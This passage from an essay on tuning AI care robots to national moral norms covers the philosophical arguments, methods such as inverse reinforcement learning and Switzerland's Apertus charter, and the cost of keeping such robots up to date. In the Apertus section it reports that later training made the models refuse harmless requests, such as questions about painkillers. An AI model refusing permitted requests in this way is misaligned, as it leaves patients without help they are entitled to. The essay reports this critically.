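He limits this right. A people may not single out particular groups for worse treatment, give up its own future right to decide, or exclude some members from deciding. It may redistribute its own income but not a neighbouring nation's. A law in B requiring robots to deflect every patient's questions about cancer could meet these conditions, because anyone can fall ill, but a law requiring them to deflect only an unpopular minority's questions would not.

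*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that a legitimate process does not guarantee good norms, since majorities have often endorsed exclusion and discrimination. Walzer can grant this, because he distinguishes knowing the right decision from having the right to make it. On his view, the engineer may criticise B's law and campaign against it, but she may not quietly override it.

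The objection is harder to answer when someone asks which matters a people may decide wrongly. A universalist may think that a patient has a right to know her own diagnosis, whatever the voters prefer. She would then let B decide who breaks bad news and how long a robot may wait for a doctor, but not whether the patient ever finds out. The strength of the argument from self-government may also depend on what the law makes the robot do. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* holds that a law compelling a machine to state a falsehood leaves it with no acceptable output, while a law compelling it to omit something is milder. The argument is therefore stronger for a robot that only fetches a doctor than for one that falsely answers "no".

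The argument also assumes that the government is entitled to speak for its people. If a dictator orders the robots in B to deflect, the people of B have not made that decision. Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, says that foreigners should normally presume some fit between a government and its community, because they know too little about the community's history and loyalties to judge. A state can therefore count as legitimate for foreigners even when its own citizens have every right to rebel. The presumption fails when a government massacres or enslaves people, or when one nation within a state is in active revolt.

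But Walzer was writing about invasion, and declining to build a robot is very different. His presumption may forbid A to force different robots on a tyranny in B, but it does not oblige A's firms to supply the robots the tyrant wants. Nor does it support the robot that reports slaves who talk of escaping. Walzer denies that slaves take part in any process of self-determination, so a vote among their owners could not count as the people's decision about them.

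### Non-imposition

Premise 3 of this argument is a judgment meant to hold for everyone, which a universalist can accept more easily than a relativist.

1. Reasonable people disagree about values, and evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree.
2. Designing a powerful machine around one moral doctrine imposes that doctrine on people who reject it.
3. It is wrong to impose a doctrine on people in this way.
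4. A few countries build most of the powerful machines.

Therefore, other nations should be able to have machines tuned to their own norms.

The first two premises come from the philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory would probably be unable to persuade everyone else of it. Building that theory into AI would still force it on people who disagreed, and with powerful technologies this could lead to domination. On the last premise, Levy Daniel notes that the companies developing the technology are mainly in the United States and China. Researchers have also measured a Western leaning in language models.

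Gabriel considers aligning AI with the principles of justice that its own society endorses, which is close to national tuning. This would largely avoid imposing values on people, because they would live under principles they had accepted. Americans already do something similar when they criticise parole algorithms for departing from their legal system's idea of fairness.

Gabriel thinks national tuning can succeed only up to a point. Oppressive practices sometimes have wide support, and only "a naive form of cultural relativism" would permit all of them. Societies with decent principles can still conflict because their principles differ. Advanced AI may also be hard to divide by nation, just as the internet's basic design has shaped its use everywhere despite governments' attempts to localise it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different outlooks could share.

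Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, question whether a machine's values coerce anyone. Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or go to the butcher herself, is no more coerced than a shopper whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. If everyone had to shop through that assistant, she would be coerced, and the people who set its rules would be coercing her through the machine. If this is right, giving users a choice of machines may be enough to avoid imposing values on them, and national machines are unnecessary.

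A defender of national tuning can reply that a hospital patient has no such choice. The hospital bought one kind of robot, and at midnight it may be the only thing she can ask. But the same objection applies to national tuning, because a robot that follows B's national norm imposes it on every patient in B who rejects it, and they can't switch either. For many of the older Korean Americans in the Los Angeles survey, a robot tuned to the American majority would be as much of an imposition as an imported one.

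Political philosophers have found the same pattern in arguments for independence. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* argues that colonies have a claim to independence because persistently alienated groups have an interest in redrawing political boundaries, and that this interest may justify self-determination in other cases. A minority that feels permanently alienated within B could therefore make the same complaint against B that B makes against foreign firms.

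Non-imposition thus supports letting patients choose wherever they can, and supports national rules, if at all, only where they can't. Even then, a national rule may override just as many people as a foreign one. Its advantage is that citizens who dislike it can try to vote it out, which is the argument from self-government again. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that any voting procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as that every vote should count equally, and some of the people it binds may reasonably reject them.

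### Fit

Some reasons for tuning a machine are more practical.

1. A machine that ignores what the people around it expect is likely to be misunderstood or distrusted, and may do harm.
2. These expectations differ between nations.
3. Designers ought to prevent such failures where they can.

Therefore, designers should tune machines to the expectations of each nation.

Language is the clearest example. Gordon quotes Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company sells a Cantonese model, as saying that AI that cannot handle the language of local schools, health care and police is essentially useless there. Ting has a commercial interest in this claim, but a care robot that does not understand its patient clearly fails her, whatever moral norms it follows.

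In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) extend this thought to norms. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a huge, many-coloured quilt rather than seeing a deep truth more clearly. In their version, the patches are communities with lasting differences, and the stitches are courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. For example, someone who loses a lawsuit can accept the verdict because the process was valid, without sharing the judge's values.

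Leibo and colleagues criticize what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the claim that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would agree on a single ethics. They compare it to the parallel postulate in geometry, which mathematicians can accept or replace and get a consistent theory either way. They think the axiom is a poor choice for AI because some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. They also fear that people who expect convergence will treat anyone who disagrees as simply mistaken, and that trying to build in the one correct set of values could become coercive.

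Persistent disagreement doesn't refute the axiom, since nobody has ever debated ethics under ideal conditions. But hospitals don't run under ideal conditions either, so a designer who expects A and B to agree eventually about what to tell patients still has to decide what the robot says this year. A universalist can therefore support national tuning, believing that there is a right answer about the patient but doubting that everyone will accept it in time.

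Leibo and colleagues call their view pragmatism and deny that it is relativism. The denial is only partly convincing, because they also hold that even what people ordinarily call facts depends on standards of justification that vary between cultures. A universalist can set that claim aside and still adopt their practical proposals. They want machines to have more information about their surroundings, communities to shape the norms of the machines they use, and developers to keep updating those norms. They also want to spread decisions among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

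They argue for fit by predicting that a machine trained on the norms of one social setting will seem rude, obtuse or even hostile in another, and that people will trust it less. They report no experiment that tests this. The social settings they discuss are often much smaller than nations. In one example, a joke that would be fine from an AI that helps write comedy is unacceptable from one that gives technical support. A hospice and an emergency department in the same city may also need robots that talk quite differently.

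Fit also raises a moral problem. In a slave-holding society, a robot would have to report runaways to fit in and be trusted. The sensible reply is that fit gives the designer only a prima facie duty, which mostly justifies adjusting the robot's manners. If patients in B would hear a blunt "Yes, it's malignant" as cruelty, or as a sign that death is hours away, the robot can, without deceiving anyone, speak more gently, wait for the relatives to arrive and let the doctor lead.

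Designers may find it hard to tell manners from principles, however. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people usually can't tell which of their own society's rules matter for cooperation and which are merely "silly", because they learned both the same way and face the same disapproval for breaking either. If so, a nurse's indignation when the robot breaks a rule is weak evidence that the rule is important.

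### Diversity as insurance

A relativist who accepts premise 2 of the original argument can't use this one, because it assumes that a whole society's code can be wrong.

1. Nobody knows for certain which moral code is right.
2. If machines everywhere follow one code, they repeat any error in it everywhere.
3. If nations' machines follow different codes, an error in one code does limited damage, and people can compare the results.

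Therefore, it is better for nations to have machines tuned to different codes.

Gabriel gives a reason to take the first premise seriously. People in the past accepted many injustices, so he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. If robots worldwide had been built to the standard of American doctors in 1961, they would have kept cancer diagnoses from patients.

Some invented figures show what this insurance provides. Suppose ten nations use care robots, and any code has a 20% chance of being badly wrong on some question. If the nations share one code, there is a 20% chance that the robots go wrong in all ten. If they use ten codes whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten go wrong is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one does is 89%. On average, the robots go wrong in two nations in either case. Diversity does not make errors rarer, so it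 is worth having only if one error shared by everyone is worse than the same number of separate ones. That seems plausible, because a shared error is harder to notice when no nation has better results to compare against.

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in hiring and lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each of them alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning uniformity by a quick analogy with agriculture, where relying on a single crop leaves farms vulnerable to a single shock. It gives more weight to the objection that many algorithms together provide better information than one.

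These results apply only partly to morals. A lender eventually finds out who repaid a loan. Hospitals in A and B can similarly compare whether patients who know their diagnosis live as long as those who don't. But if A counts it a success when the patient understands her illness, and B when she is calm, comparing outcomes won't settle which hospital treats her better. The argument also doesn't justify keeping every existing code in use. Someone who is certain that slavery is wrong has no reason to preserve a slave-holding code in case they are mistaken.

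National machines may also be less independent than they appear. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) reports experiments on whether systems with shared components tend to fail the same individuals. Sharing training data reliably made this worse, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how developers adapted it. Ten national robots built on one foreign model, as Latam-GPT is built on LLaMA, could all misread a frightened patient's question in the same way. If each robot had a 20% chance of error, the chance that all ten go wrong would then be much closer to 20% than to the one in ten million expected if their errors were independent.

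Finally, the insurance covers only errors whose damage stays within one country. If one country's code lets its laboratory machines handle dangerous viruses carelessly, people in the other nine can die. Separate codes are worse than a single one for errors like this, because the 89% chance that at least one nation errs becomes an 89% chance of a disaster for everybody. A care robot's mistakes mostly affect its own patients, so its answer to a question about cancer is a much better candidate for national variation.

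## How machines are tuned to a nation's norms, and how well it works

Once country B has decided that its care robots should follow its own norms, engineers have to build those norms into the machine. They can ask people in B to judge cases and have a program extract the principle behind the judgments. They can have a program learn from how people in B behave. Or they can take a language model, which already contains traces of many nations' norms from its training text, and adjust it to follow B's more closely. These methods copy something close to a moral code, but not identical to one.

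### Learning a principle from judged cases

The Andersons' medical program compares two options by subtracting one option's scores on autonomy, avoiding harm and welfare from the other's. It then uses a technique called inductive logic programming to look for minimum values of these three differences that separate right choices from wrong ones. The program starts with the rule that every option is better than every other. For each training case, it receives the choice that ethicists prefer as an example of a right choice, and the same pair of options in reverse as an example of a wrong one. It tightens the rule until the rule accepts all the right choices and none of the wrong ones.

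This is how the program arrived at its principle about when to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated the principle before, although it was implicit in the ethicists' judgments.

The same method can handle the care robot. In the four invented cases below, the robot can either tell the patient, with a doctor present, that she has cancer or deflect her question. The scores are for autonomy, avoiding harm and welfare, in that order. A panel of ethicists in country A and another in country B judge all four cases.

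| Patient's situation | Telling | Deflecting | Difference | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She must choose a treatment this week | +2, −1, +2 | −2, +1, −2 | +4, −2, +4 | Tell | Tell |
| She has no choice to make yet | +2, −1, 0 | −2, +1, 0 | +4, −2, 0 | Tell | Deflect |
| She is feverish, and had asked that her son hear any news | −1, −1, 0 | +1, +1, 0 | −2, −2, 0 | Deflect | Deflect |
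| Her heart condition makes a shock dangerous tonight | +2, −2, 0 | −2, +2, 0 | +4, −4, 0 | Deflect | Deflect |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the program learns only when to tell the patient, and otherwise deflects. From panel A's verdicts, it could learn to tell her whenever telling is better for her autonomy and no more than two points worse for avoiding harm. From panel B's verdicts, it could learn to tell her only when telling is better for her welfare. Each principle fits its own panel's verdicts perfectly, and the program isn't designed to favour either one. The panels disagree about only one patient, but their robots would treat many patients differently, because most people who ask about a diagnosis probably don't have to choose a treatment that week.

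The program may still get panel B's reasons wrong. Suppose its members wanted the robot to deflect because they think the family should hear the news first. The program has no score for the family, so it fits their verdicts using welfare instead. If a patient has no living relatives and no choice to make, the robot will still deflect her question, which the panel would probably find pointless or cruel. The Andersons' method allows designers to add a duty when two cases differ ethically but have the same scores. Engineers in B could therefore add a duty to respect the family's role, but only after noticing that it was missing.

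Robots that follow the same principle can also act differently if their scores differ. If doctors in country B believe that bad news shortens lives, they may score telling the patient who has no choice to make at −2 on the duty to avoid harm. Telling is then three points worse than deflecting on that duty, so the robot would deflect even under country A's principle. The hospitals would disagree about a fact, and medical evidence could correct the score without anyone changing the principle. An advantage of explicit scores is that engineers can see where a disagreement comes from.

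The method also requires the judges to agree, and the Andersons trained their program only on cases where they believed ethicists agreed. If panel B splits over the patient with no choice to make, engineers who record every verdict would enter the same choice as both right and wrong, and no rule can satisfy both entries. They could instead follow the majority or leave the case out. But B's other three verdicts fit A's principle as well as B's, so leaving the case out would remove the only evidence that the two codes differ.

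EthEl, the Andersons' eldercare system, uses a principle to decide when to remind a patient to take medication. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The system raises the scores for reminding the patient as time passes, and issues a reminder once the scores meet the principle's conditions. A robot in B could similarly treat silence as more harmful to the patient as the day for choosing a treatment approaches, so it might deflect her question on Monday but fetch the doctor when she asks again on Thursday.

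The Andersons' principle held up on every profile outside the training cases, which is a good result, though in a very small domain of three duties and two options. They deliberately set aside the problem of how a machine would gather the information it needs, such as whether a patient is feverish or how badly she would take the news. Gathering that information may be most of what the job involves on a ward.

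### Learning from behaviour

People often follow norms that they would struggle to state to a panel. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to try to learn these norms from what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and a program learns by trial and error how to earn the most of it. The inverse method starts with people's actions and estimates the reward that would explain them.

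In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) compare this to how a child picks up the values of the people around her. They recruited 300 American adults, 190 identifying as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two chefs in adjoining kitchens earn points by delivering onion soup in 60-second rounds. In the first round, the participant has the easier kitchen, where the onions are close to the stove. The other chef, secretly a program, has to walk much further for onions and signals for help on the way. The participant can help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this takes time away from her own soup.

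Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions in the first round for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The researchers had expected such a difference, because earlier work describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist. But the gap of 0.10 is smaller than the standard deviation within either group (0.28 and 0.21), so ethnicity would be a poor predictor of a particular player's generosity. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants.

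The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. In the second, participants had the harder kitchen, and the program gave onions to a random half of them. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. Perhaps many participants in both groups follow a norm of returning help. The agents could not have learned this norm, because the researchers trained them only on the first round.

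The training data consisted of 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when she put it down. In 476 of them, she gave the onion away. The learning program estimates how rewarding each state of the game is, using features such as whether the other chef has an onion. It trains an agent to collect as much of this reward as possible, compares the states the agent reaches with those people reached, and adjusts its estimate to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the agent behaves roughly like the people it learned from.

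Oliveira and colleagues trained separate agents on the two groups. The agent trained on Latino participants placed more value on sharing relative to cooking, both in the original kitchen and in six rearranged ones. They then gave the agents a new problem, in which an agent with a regular income decides at each step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents assigned a value of 1 to having money themselves. For the other agent having money, the agent trained on Latino participants assigned a value of 0.27, and the one trained on White participants assigned 0.08. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often.

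That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers decided by hand that an onion in the game corresponds to money in the new problem. Given that choice, anyone would expect the agent that puts more weight on the other player's money to give more away. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino and White participants would differ there as the agents did. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite evidence that Maasai men in East Africa play a standard economic game differently when researchers present it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

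An earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), made larger claims. Its abstract called a universal moral code for AI difficult or even impossible to build, because cultures define morality differently, and proposed that a machine should learn the moral code of the community it works in. The published version calls building a universal code only challenging, and says the agents learned "a limited type of altruistic behavior". The later wording fits the evidence much better, because the experiment compared two groups within one nation and tested whether agents would give away onions, which is generous but hardly a moral requirement.

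For a care robot, the main weakness of the method is that people's behaviour has causes other than their morals. Suppose a robot in B watches nurses deflect patients' questions at night. The nurses may believe that relatives should hear the news first, or they may have 30 patients and no doctor on duty. A program that infers a reward from their conduct could easily mistake the effects of a staff shortage for a moral value. It would also learn from the nurses' lapses, including ones they regret.

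Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent could learn prejudice and discrimination from a group where these are common. They suggest filtering what the agent learns and does so that it doesn't discriminate or break the law. This is sensible, but engineers would have to take the standard for the filters from somewhere other than the group's behaviour, such as a court or a panel like the Andersons'.

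### Instructions that name a country

Most recent work on national tuning concerns language models. Such a model learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing, and its developers then train it further to act as an assistant. To tune a care robot that uses a language model, a hospital can give the model instructions before each conversation, train it further on local examples, or choose a model built for the nation.

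The easiest method is to give the model written instructions. The hospital might write, "You work in a hospital in country B. Follow local norms about bad news." Instructions don't retrain the model, so it can rely only on what it has already learned about B. If foreigners wrote most of the training text about B, the robot may follow their idea of how families there behave.

In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues tested this method on five OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. They used ten questions from international values surveys, about topics such as the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people and whether abortion is justifiable. Political scientists use the answers to place countries on a map with two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression.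 When the researchers named no country, all five models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person who was born and lives in a particular country. For the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to people's real answers in 71% to 81% of countries and territories. It didn't help in the rest, so a hospital couldn't assume that naming its country would bring the robot's answers closer to those of local people. These figures are out of date because developers have since replaced all five models.

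A more lasting problem is that such measurements may not mean anything. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested three assumptions behind them and found little support for any. The first is that a model's closeness to a culture doesn't depend on how researchers ask the questions, but results changed with the format of the questions. The second is that a model which matches a culture on some issues will match it on others, but agreement on some dimensions of culture did not predict agreement on others. The third is that instructions can reliably make a model represent a given culture, but models behaved erratically when told to take a particular culture's perspective.

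Newer models may follow an instruction about a country more steadily than the ones Khan and colleagues tested. But their criticism also applies to how models are tested, so anyone who tests a newer model still has to vary the questions to find out. If a robot's answer about cancer depends on whether the hospital's form lists "tell the patient" first or second, the robot has no stable norm for the hospital to approve. B should therefore test the instruction on many wordings of the patient's question, and on subjects the instruction doesn't mention.

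### Fine-tuning on local examples

Unlike an instruction, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers collect examples of the conduct they want and train the model further on them until it tends to act similarly without being told. The hospital in B could record conversations between nurses and patients, discard the bad ones, and fine-tune a model on the rest. Deciding which ones are bad would take moral judgment, and the nurse who disagrees with B's practice might keep conversations that her colleagues would discard.

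Good training examples are scarce, so researchers have tried generating them. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had language models play characters in social situations adapted to different cultures and then fine-tuned models on the resulting conversations. This brought various kinds of model closer to the cultures' values, as measured by the World Values Survey.

The approach is ingenious, but it can reinforce stereotypes about a culture because models write the conversations. If a model's training has left it with the stereotype that families in B always hide bad news, it will write scenes in which they do, and fine-tuning on those scenes will strengthen the stereotype. Comparison with survey answers gives some protection, but only on the subjects the survey covers, and international values surveys don't include questions about who should hear a biopsy result.

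### Switzerland's Apertus and its charter

Training a national model from scratch gives developers the most control but costs far more. Switzerland's Apertus is a good case to study because its developers published their data, methods and values along with the models. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first versions, released in September 2025, have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

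Apertus was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, not mainly on Swiss text. The national element is strongest in the Swiss AI Charter, which the project's first technical report, *Apertus* (2025), prints in full. The charter's 11 articles draw on what its drafters describe as Switzerland's constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity.

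The developers used the charter to train Apertus on controversial topics. For each question, they collected answers from several language models, including one that played a character based on the charter, and ten answers from Apertus itself. Another language model, given the whole charter, rated each answer from 1 to 9. Training pushed Apertus towards answers with higher rewards. An answer's reward was the share of Apertus's ten answers whose ratings it equalled or beat, so an answer rated 7 earned 0.8 if eight of the ten were rated 7 or lower.

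The judge was Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a Chinese model decided many thousands of times what Swiss principles require. The developers checked its ratings by having a model make good answers steadily worse and testing whether the judge detected the decline. This shows that the judge can tell a good answer from a damaged one, but not that it interprets deference to local authorities as a Swiss citizen would.

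To find out whether the charter expresses Swiss values, the developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Agreement that chatbots should follow the principles averaged 97.3%, excluding neutral answers. It was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article against giving licensed professional advice. *Apertus* treats these results as evidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values. They are evidence that Swiss residents don't object to it, but the survey had no comparison group abroad, and people in most countries would presumably also agree that a chatbot should be accurate and prevent harm.

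The residents also ranked the articles by importance. They put reasoning from verified facts well ahead of everything else, and also rated preventing harm and keeping humans in control as important. The article on collective decisions, arguably the most Swiss part of the charter, was among the lowest. It puts consensus above winner-take-all outcomes and local solutions above central ones. It may rank low because people rarely ask a chatbot to make collective decisions, but the ranking suggests that most of what residents want from an AI is not very specific to their country.

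The charter gives fairly clear guidance about the patient who asks "Do I have cancer?". It requires the AI to be honest, avoid paternalistic interventions and direct people to qualified professionals. A robot that followed it would probably fetch a doctor and would not deny the diagnosis. The charter also requires respect for legitimate differences in cultural values, which might be relevant if the patient's relatives came from country B. When values conflict, the AI should admit the conflict and explain any compromise. This is difficult to do on a hospital ward, because telling the patient that her question is being balanced against her family's request for silence would reveal the diagnosis.

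*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version and includes a score for how closely the models follow the charter. In a new final stage of training for the smaller model, a judge, again a Qwen model, read each answer alongside the charter and wrote advice on how to improve it. Training then made the smaller model more likely to give the answer it would have given with the advice. The table follows the smaller model through its training and also includes SwitzerlandQA, a test of knowledge about Switzerland in five languages.

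| Training completed | Charter score | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 33.4% | 65.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 64.4% |
| Preference training | 56.8% | 64.6% |
| Charter training | 66.7% | 64.6% |

The charter score doubled while the model's knowledge of Switzerland stayed about the same. A developer therefore can't infer how well a model follows a country's declared values from how much it knows about that country, or the reverse.

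About two thirds of the improvement in the charter score came from preference training, in which the model learns to produce answers that a judge prefers. At that stage, the judge rated the smaller model's answers only on helpfulness. The charter training added another 9.9 points. The larger model reached 72.2% even though its developers had dropped charter training at this stage after a technical fault. Gains from helpfulness are legitimate because the charter's first article asks for helpful answers. But if general training in helpfulness can raise the score this much, a high score is weak evidence that a model has learned anything particularly Swiss.

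Two foreign models also outscored Switzerland's national model on questions about Switzerland. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the larger Apertus 1.5 scored 69.8% on SwitzerlandQA, while Google's Gemma 4, with fewer than half as many parameters, scored 77.8% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 74.3%. This may be partly because the Apertus developers train only on openly available data and respect website owners' requests not to use their content. A Zurich hospital that wanted a robot to get local facts right might do better with a foreign model and a Swiss instruction.

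The case for Apertus rests more on control and openness. Anyone can read the charter, object to an article and see how the developers used it, and the project has said it plans to open the charter to wider public revision.

Tuning also had side effects. Xu and colleagues report that the later stages of training made both models much more cautious and far more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. On a ward, a robot tuned this way might refuse to discuss a patient's painkillers because the question resembles one about overdoses, and a hospital that looked only at the charter score would not see the problem.

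### A trial with care-home residents

The CARESSES project, which the European Union and Japan funded from 2017 to 2020, tested cultural tuning with people in care. Its engineers gave Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, knowledge about different cultures that helped it choose how to greet a resident and what to talk about. The robot used a person's culture only as a first guess about their preferences. If a Japanese resident didn't like tea, it was supposed to remember that and stop bringing it up.

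Chris Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the project's final randomised trial in care homes in England and Japan. Some residents spent up to 18 hours over two weeks with a robot running the full system, others had a robot with a more limited version, and a third group received their usual care. Only 33 residents completed the trial. Emotional wellbeing improved significantly among residents who had the full system, compared with those who received usual care. But the difference was also significant when the researchers combined the two robot groups, so having a robot to talk to may have mattered more than its cultural knowledge. Loneliness fell slightly among residents with robots, but not significantly.

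CARESSES tested manners and conversation, not morals. Greeting a resident correctly and asking about the right festivals can make her feel respected, and engineers who get these wrong may upset her. But the robot in the trial did not have to choose between a resident's wishes and her family's. Even a large and clearly positive result would not have shown whether a hospital robot in B should deflect a question about cancer.

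The idea of culture as a first guess might still transfer to moral questions. A robot in B could start by assuming that a patient wants her relatives to hear bad news before she does, then ask her before any test results arrive. The national norm would then matter mainly for patients who had not yet answered.

### Survey answers and conduct on the ward

Researchers usually measure how well a language model is tuned to a nation by comparing its answers with survey results. But a model that matched the survey perfectly could still make a robot behave badly. In country D, where opinion on telling patients splits 55 to 45, such a model would answer "tell" 55% of the time and "don't tell" 45% of the time. A robot that acted on each answer would be choosing at random whether to tell a patient.

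If everyone in D wants the same for herself as for others, this robot would act against the wishes of about 495 of 1,000 patients. It would withhold the diagnosis from 45% of the 550 who want to know and disclose it to 55% of the 450 who don't. A robot that always followed the majority would act against the wishes of only 450, although its survey answers would resemble those of the people of D much less.

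Survey questions are also often clearer than the questions patients ask. A woman who suspects she is dying may ask whether she will be home for her daughter's wedding. The robot has to recognise what she is asking, remember what she said at admission, notice that her son has just come in and decide whether to answer now. A model can predict exactly what people in B think about disclosure and still fail at every one of these steps. It might also state B's norm correctly on a questionnaire but revert to its original training with a frightened patient and tell her everything.

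Better tests would look at conduct. In 2000, the philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a moral version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. An evaluator reads paired descriptions of what a person and a machine did in a moral dilemma, without knowing which is which. The machine fails if the evaluator judges it the less moral of the two significantly more often than the person. Allen and his colleagues saw that this test might be too easy, since people often behave badly. The Andersons suggested comparing the machine with a trained ethicist instead, and comparing the reasons each gives.

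A hospital in B could adapt this test before using the robot with patients. Actors could play the patient and her relatives and bring up the question about cancer in dozens of ways, with the robot and experienced nurses handling the same scenes. People from B would then judge written accounts of what the robot and the nurses did. The hospital should report the verdicts of former patients and of relatives separately, because relatives may approve of a robot that patients feel has deceived them, and averaging the two groups would hide that disagreement.

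## The cost of keeping national machines up to date across generations

A robot that passes such a test will still go out of date, because other people will eventually replace the nurses and former patients who judge it, and they may want something different from it. *A/IS culture and context* warns that norms fade as fewer people follow them, and that new technology creates new ones, such as those about using mobile phones in public. The norms a machine starts with therefore won't be enough, and someone will have to pay to update them.

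### The cost argument

The expense suggests an objection to national machines that does not depend on whether relativism is true.

1. Nations' moral codes change while their machines are in use.
2. When a code changes, engineers have to revise the machines that follow it.
3. If each nation has its own machines, each pays to build them and then to revise them for as long as it uses them.
4. Nations could get nearly the same benefits for much less money by sharing most of the work.

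Therefore, nations should not each build their own machines.

Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) come closest in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, but they write about care robots for the elderly and about regions rather than nations. They cite an estimate that adapting a self-driving car's rule book to one place takes nearly 200 rules, and a proposal that the public help write them through a nationwide consultation. Repeating this across many regions, and again as ethical standards change, may not be economically viable. Manufacturers could pass the expense on, which might make the robots unaffordable for the people who would benefit most, or they could stop making any ethical claims for their products.

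Ramanayake and Nallur propose a way to make tuning require little work. Their simulated robot reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine, and sometimes detects that she has acknowledged a reminder but not taken the dose. Its rules require it to report this to a care worker, but it may instead record the missed dose or remind her again if the exception fits its "character" and similar past cases in its memory support it. The character consists of three adjustable numbers: the weight the robot gives to her autonomy, the weight it gives to her wellbeing, and the risk it accepts. An engineer can adapt the robot to a care home that values independence more highly by raising the number for autonomy.

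That adjustment would take almost no work, but it might not be enough when a norm reverses. The judgments in the robot's memory came from one practitioner with over ten years' experience in care homes. If a similar robot had rules requiring it to deflect questions about cancer, and its remembered judgments came from a typical American doctor in 1961, hardly any of those judgments would support telling a patient the diagnosis. The robot would keep deflecting however high an engineer set the number for autonomy, so somebody would have to collect new judgments.

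### How fast a norm can reverse

American doctors' norm about telling patients they have cancer reversed within one nurse's career, according to two surveys that Blackhall and colleagues cite. In 1961, Donald Oken surveyed 219 doctors in Chicago and found that about 90% generally did not tell patients. In 1979, Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 264 doctors at a university hospital, and 97% preferred to tell. Neither survey covered American doctors as a whole, but the choice of hospital can hardly explain so large a change.

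An engineer in 1961 would have struggled to predict this. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* collects earlier American surveys that, if anything, suggest the opposite trend. In 1953, 31% of 442 Philadelphia doctors said they always told patients the details of the diagnosis, and in 1960 only 16% of 5,000 doctors said they always told them. The samples differed, so the decline may not have been real, but anyone who extended the trend would have expected doctors to tell patients even less often.

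The public disagreed with the doctors. In surveys for the American Cancer Society, 63% of adults in 1948, 64% in 1955 and 60% in 1962 said that doctors should tell patients they have cancer. The cost of updating an American robot would therefore have depended on whose norm it followed. A robot tuned to public opinion would have needed no change during those years, while one tuned to doctors' opinion would soon have needed a complete reversal.

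The doctors may not have changed their principles either. The same article lists the nature of the disease among the reasons for their earlier reticence. As treatment improves, patients have more decisions to make and benefit more from knowing the diagnosis. A program like the Andersons' could reflect this with a new score while keeping the same principle. Such an update takes less work than changing the principle, because many countries can use the same medical evidence.

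Nations' values also move in different directions. *Worldwide divergence of values* compared countries' average answers to 40 World Values Survey questions over time and found that the gaps between countries had grown for 27 of the questions. The trend was modest, with a median correlation of 0.28 between time and the spread of answers, but it is evidence against the hope that nations will soon agree and need only one machine. It is weaker evidence of how often machines will need updates, because a nation needs them just as much when its values move towards its neighbours' as when they move away.

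### Twenty nations over sixty years

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 20 nations each build their own care robot, use it for 60 years and update its norms every five years, which makes 12 updates. Suppose also that each robot costs 100 units to build and 40 per update. Each nation then pays 100 + 12 × 40 = 580, and together they pay 11,600. Updates account for 9,600 of this, so the price of the first version is a poor guide to a nation's total cost.

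Suppose instead that the nations share one base machine with the same costs, and each adds a local layer containing its own norms, which costs 5 units to build and 2 per update. The base costs 580. Each local layer costs 5 + 12 × 2 = 29, so 20 of them cost another 580. The total is 1,160, a tenth of what separate machines cost.

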